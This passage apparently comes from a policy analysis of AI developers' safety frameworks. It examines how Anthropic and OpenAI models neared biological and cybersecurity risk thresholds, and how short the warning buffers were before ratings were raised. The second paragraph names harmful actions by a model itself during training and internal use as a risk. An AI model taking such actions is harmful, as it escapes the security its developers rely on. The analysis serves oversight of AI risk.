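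On a less favourable reading, the safety margins were almost gone by the time the companies acted. In a single generation, over about three months, Anthropic went from a model for which it could rule out reaching the threshold to one for which it could not. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and its next major model met Critical. OpenAI's first public warning that Critical was close concerned that same next model and came only 25 days before its final rating. A safety buffer is supposed to trigger a warning on a weaker model, while there is still time to prepare for a stronger one.

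Whether the warnings came in time depends on the danger. For misuse by customers, they did, because a developer can hold back a finished model until its safeguards are ready, as OpenAI did with Astra. For theft of the weights or harmful actions by the model itself, the buffer in cybersecurity was effectively zero, because these risks begin during training and internal use. OpenAI was already running Astra internally when it discovered that some of this work did not meet the security requirements for a model that might be Critical.

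After giving a model a precautionary rating, a developer also has to work out how far the model is from the next threshold. Anthropic assumed that Opus 4 was past its first biological-weapons threshold, but had weaker tests for the next one. OpenAI had the same difficulty after February 2026, when it applied the safeguards for High to one model after another without a published measure of the distance to Critical. Critical is the highest level in its framework, so OpenAI has no further cyber threshold for assessing Astra's successors.
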